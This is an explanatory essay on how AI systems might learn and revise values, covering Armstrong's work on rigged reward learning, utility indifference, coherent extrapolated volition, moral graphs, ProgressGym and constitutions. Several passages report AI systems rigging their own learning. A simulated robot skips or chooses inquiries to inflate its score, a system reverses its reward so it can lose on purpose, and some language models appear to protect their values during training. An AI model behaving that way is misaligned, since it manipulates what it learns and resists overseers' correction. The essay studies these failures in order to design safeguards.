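*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulation that produced this behaviour. A robot on a small grid could collect money, worth 10 if it was meant to be a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 if it was meant to be a doctor. Each move took 0.1 off its score. The robot could find out which career was right by visiting its "mother" or "father", and until then it treated the two careers as equally likely. When both parents would have said "doctor", it learned to go straight for the money without asking.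 It expected to score 4.9 this way and less than 1 if it asked, but by the correct standard it scored −0.1. When the mother would have said "banker", it visited her before collecting the money, even though her answer was certain and the detour lowered its score by 0.4.

The robot's behavior follows from one way of combining learning with acting, and developers don't train today's language models in quite this way. In experiments, however, some language models have behaved during training in ways that appear to protect their existing values.

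### Making an inquiry impossible to rig

The remedy is to require that no action can shift the expected result of the inquiry. For every action the system could take and every candidate value, the system's expected probability for that value after the action must equal its current probability. Armstrong calls this "conservation of expected ethics". It builds into the system's design the rule that a change one trusts has no known direction.

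A survey of the whole town satisfies the rule because it is equally likely to move the probability that catches are the right aim from 0.5 to 1 or to 0, so the average stays at 0.5. A survey of the anglers' club would move the probability to 1 every time, so a system that obeys the rule has to ignore the club's answer and leave the probability at 0.5. The system can then expect only 5 from the biased survey, compared with 7 from the honest one, so it still has an incentive to learn but no longer has one to rig the survey.

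But a system can satisfy this rule and still manipulate what it learns. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a system about to play chess. A coin toss decides its colour, and normally it gets a reward if it wins. Before the toss, it can choose to reverse the reward, so that it gets one if its opponent wins. Either way, there is a 50 per cent chance that it will be rewarded for a win by white, so the choice doesn't shift the expected result. The system will still reverse the reward, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

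They therefore define a stricter standard, under which facts outside the system's control must determine what it ought to value, and its actions can only reveal those facts. They also show how to make any learning process meet this standard. Suppose that in an hour someone will write the system's goal on a piece of paper. If the developers tell the system to pursue whatever goal is written there, it can write the goal itself. It would gain nothing by doing so if they instead told it to pursue the goal that would have been written had nobody switched it on.

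For the river, this would mean following the answer residents would have given if the system had never existed. Suppose the system finds a rare mussel living under the fallen tree, and residents who read its report come to care about the mussel. They would not have cared without the system, so the safeguard against manipulation also excludes this moral discovery, unless the developers thought to make an exception for such reports.

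Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that if people can modify the learning process while it is running, a system can almost certainly rig it, so developers have to settle a great deal rigorously in advance. This makes the problem of the fixed list harder to escape, because developers must specify beforehand what will count as evidence about what matters. If they let people add new kinds of evidence later, they also give the system new ways to influence what it learns.

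Armstrong offers another design that doesn't treat values as hypotheses at all. People can replace the system's goal, u, with a new one, v, whenever they choose, and the system receives compensation that makes it indifferent to the change. Leaving out a constant, its score after the change is

v − (expected v after the change) + (expected u if the change had failed)

Suppose the system expects to achieve 10 for catches, and the town switches it to visitors' enjoyment, for which it expects to achieve 4. Its expected score is then 4 − 4 + 10 = 10, the same as if nothing had changed. A switch from enjoyment to catches would likewise leave its score at 4, so the system gains nothing by blocking or provoking a change. The new goal could also be something nobody had thought of when they built the system, such as protecting the mussel.

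A system that is indifferent to changes in its goal has no reason to protect the equipment that lets people make those changes, and it might build other systems that lack such equipment. It would also sacrifice anything it was going to value later for a slight gain now. For example, a system that manages a fishery might drain a marsh to catch a few more fish the day before its goal is switched to protecting wildlife. It will also accept a bad change as readily as a good one, so the outcome depends on the people who decide when to change its goal and what to change it to.

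### Who decides that an update is an improvement

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, in which a powerful system would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. The system would then act on those wishes where they agree.

Asking what people would want under stated conditions allows for values that nobody yet holds. It could also meet the strict standard against manipulation, because the answer doesn't depend on what a system does to people. But the developers would have to state the conditions, and philosophers disagree about which idealised selves should count. The result could also be hard to check. Yudkowsky used "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person it came from, and he thought some wishes might be so distant that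 the person would find them incomprehensible.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that Yudkowsky's proposal treats people as black boxes, whose wishes a system has to infer by watching and simulating them. They would rather collect people's values openly and record moral learning in steps small enough for other people to judge.

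In the moral graph approach, a value is a set of things that a person attends to when making certain choices and regards as part of living well. On abortion, "pro-choice" would be too vague to count, but looking for ways to help someone make her own decision would qualify. One value is wiser than another in a given situation if a person who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second. The first may clarify what was important about the second, or balance it with something else that matters. A moral graph maps these judgements, with an arrow from each value to any value that people consider wiser.

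They tried this with 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three messages that a chatbot might receive: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose ten-year-old wouldn't do his homework, and one from someone asking what weapons the January 6 rioters had used. GPT-4 then interviewed the participants about what a chatbot should consider in replying. It could ask about choices they had made themselves, which was a useful check because, as Meaning Labs points out, people recognise many values they have never adopted. It summarised each person's value on a card.

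Next, participants read three stories by GPT-4 in which someone moved from one value to another, and said whether the person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers added an arrow from the first value to the second. The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop. Afterwards, 89 per cent of participants felt that the process had represented them well. After seeing one value that others ranked above their own and one that others ranked below it, 89 per cent also thought their value's position was fair.

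Klingefjord and colleagues looked for the wisest values using PageRank, a method for ranking web pages that passes credit along links. Here, each link runs from one value to another that people judged wiser. Suppose many people think that listening to a friend is wiser than advising her, and a few think that helping her put her own view into words is wiser still. Listening has more direct votes, but helping her find the words ranks first because it receives the credit that listening has collected. The researchers tested whether this method would favour people with relevant experience. In 60 conversations where participants said they had had an abortion or considered one, the most common value was "informed autonomy". As the researchers added more people's judgements, this value rose to the top by PageRank but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. The result is promising but covers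 only one value and one question. PageRank also gives a lot of influence to the few people who judge the last step in a chain of values.

The stories are the weakest part of the study. The researchers had GPT-4 write each one so that the change would sound like a gain in wisdom, and they accept that a convincing story may have swayed participants. A skilful writer could present the recruit's growing obedience as his discovery of what he had always wanted from friendship. The researchers could measure this effect by showing some participants the same change in reverse.

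New participants can add values to a moral graph that its designers never imagined. Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a system much more capable than people could also add values, which people would then check. Each step would need approval only from people who could understand it, but a long series of acceptable steps might end somewhere the first participants would have rejected. The researchers found that people usually endorsed values one step away from their own, and say that longer chains need more research. They also expect the graph to do poorly in situations where no human has yet become wise.

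History is another possible standard. For *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 18 language models on historical texts, two for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, to represent people of the time. The system being tested queries these models one century after another. In one task it must keep up with their values as they change, and in another it must predict later values from earlier ones. In the third, these models also learn from the system's answers, so a system that repeats the values of its day can slow changes in their values, much as an assistant with an outdated picture of its user can slow changes in the user's.

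For the second and third tasks, Qiu and colleagues measure progress by how close the values come to those of later centuries. This assumes that later values are better, so even the coin-tossing society would seem to make progress. In the collected texts, for example, the prominence of religion peaks in the sixteenth century and drops steeply after the seventeenth. A system that predicted the drop would score well whether or not the drop was an improvement. The historical models also represent their centuries imperfectly. They began as modern language models, so the thirteenth-century one may keep some modern attitudes, and they can learn only from people who left writing behind. The tests still seem useful for finding out whether a way of training systems can keep up with changing values, but someone else has to judge which changes are worth keeping up with.

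Developers can also make that decision themselves, by writing a set of principles known as a constitution. In the usual method, a model criticises and revises its own answers using the principles, and the developers train it on the results. The principles are often too general to settle hard cases. Spizzirri observes that an instruction to be helpful and harmless contains a conflict between two values but doesn't resolve it. Public input doesn't necessarily make the principles more precise. One constitution that drew on it included the principle of choosing the response with the most good qualities.

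In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic tries to explain its reasons and asks the model to treat ethics as an open field of inquiry in which both of them may be wrong. Anthropic also says that it expects to revise the document. For now, however, it puts human oversight ahead of the model's own ethical judgement. The model may object to an instruction and decline to take part, but it may not deceive the people who oversee it or resist their attempts to correct it. Anthropic's reason is that training is imprecise, so a model could have bad values without being able to tell. A model might therefore make a moral discovery and argue for it, but people would decide whether to train later models accordingly. If they wrongly rejected the discovery, later models would not be trained on it until they changed their minds.

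### Whether updating the content is enough

All these designs keep something fixed while the values change, such as a list of candidates, a definition of "wiser" or a rule about who has the last word. Spizzirri argues that systems which act with little supervision will need more than regular updates. His argument combines three old philosophical problems. Records of what people choose don't establish what they ought to choose. Values such as liberty and equality may have no common measure, in which case no single score can rank every outcome. And a capable system changes the world its developers had in mind when they defined its values, as the assistant did with consent.

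He thinks that the usual solutions interfere with one another. For example, developers could keep several scores instead of one, to avoid measuring liberty and equality on the same scale. But the system must eventually choose an action, so it needs some way to weigh the scores. If the developers take the weights from people's choices, they face the first problem again, and by the time they have finished, the system may have changed what the scores mean.

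Spizzirri traces the trouble to what he calls closure, when a set of values stops responding to the life it is meant to guide. He distinguishes four kinds: developers may freeze a system's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), fix the objective it pursues, let human oversight lapse, or fix the concepts it uses to think about value. He counts a system as closed if its objective and concepts are both fixed, even if its parameters keep changing. A survey about the river, whether monthly or hourly, would give the system new figures for catches and visitors but would never introduce wildlife as a consideration. He proposes instead a system that forms its values through continuing interaction with people and with the consequences of its actions, and that can revise its concepts.

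Spizzirri's point about concepts is his strongest, and the river and the corridor both support it. The other two problems affect people as much as machines, and he accepts that an open system would not solve them. It would still learn from what people happen to say and do, and still have to choose between liberty and equality case by case. He also cites experiments by Lynch and colleagues (2025), in which models with access to tools misbehaved more often than ordinary tests had suggested. These experiments show that good behaviour in one setting is a poor guide to behaviour in another, but not that fixed values were the cause. A system with open values might have the same fault.

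There is also a case for keeping something fixed, because nobody can check a system without a fixed standard. Suppose an inspector gives a system the same 100 moral problems every month, and this month it answers 12 of them differently. If its values are supposed to be fixed, all 12 changes are faults, but if they are supposed to develop, each could be a fault or an improvement, and she has to use her own judgement to decide which. She may come to rely on the system's explanations, but the better it is at explaining, the weaker the evidence that a change is an improvement just because she was persuaded.

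An open system would also have many chances to steer its own learning, because it would get its values from conversations that it helped to shape. Spizzirri lists resistance to manipulation among the things an open system would have to demonstrate, but he doesn't yet have a design that achieves it.

Spizzirri concedes that verifying an open system is at least as hard as verifying a closed one. He answers that people can watch values develop and step in when something goes wrong, as they do with children. But psychologists recognise trouble in a child because they have seen many others grow up, and adults can usually stop a small child from doing serious damage. Neither is true of a new kind of system that may be more capable than its supervisors. Spizzirri also sees that the supervisors' own standards could become fixed and out of date, but leaves that problem unsolved.

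Unlike parents, developers can keep a copy of the system from before a change. They can give the old and new versions the same problems and, where the answers differ, show the old version the reasons for the new answer. If it accepts them, the change at least looks continuous with the old values. If it doesn't, the developers can restore the old version while they examine the disagreements. The old version may be the one that is wrong, so its refusal doesn't show that the change was bad, just as a planter's refusal to listen to arguments against slavery didn't show that slavery was right.

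A system's values can also change at different speeds. The town could let its system revise what it counts as a healthy river every month, as long as it reports each revision and the evidence for it. Changing that reporting rule could require a public hearing followed by a council vote. The system could then bring the mussel to everyone's attention within weeks, but it could not stop reporting its revisions without that vote. The reporting rule could be mistaken too, so people whom the council had left out would need a way to reopen it.
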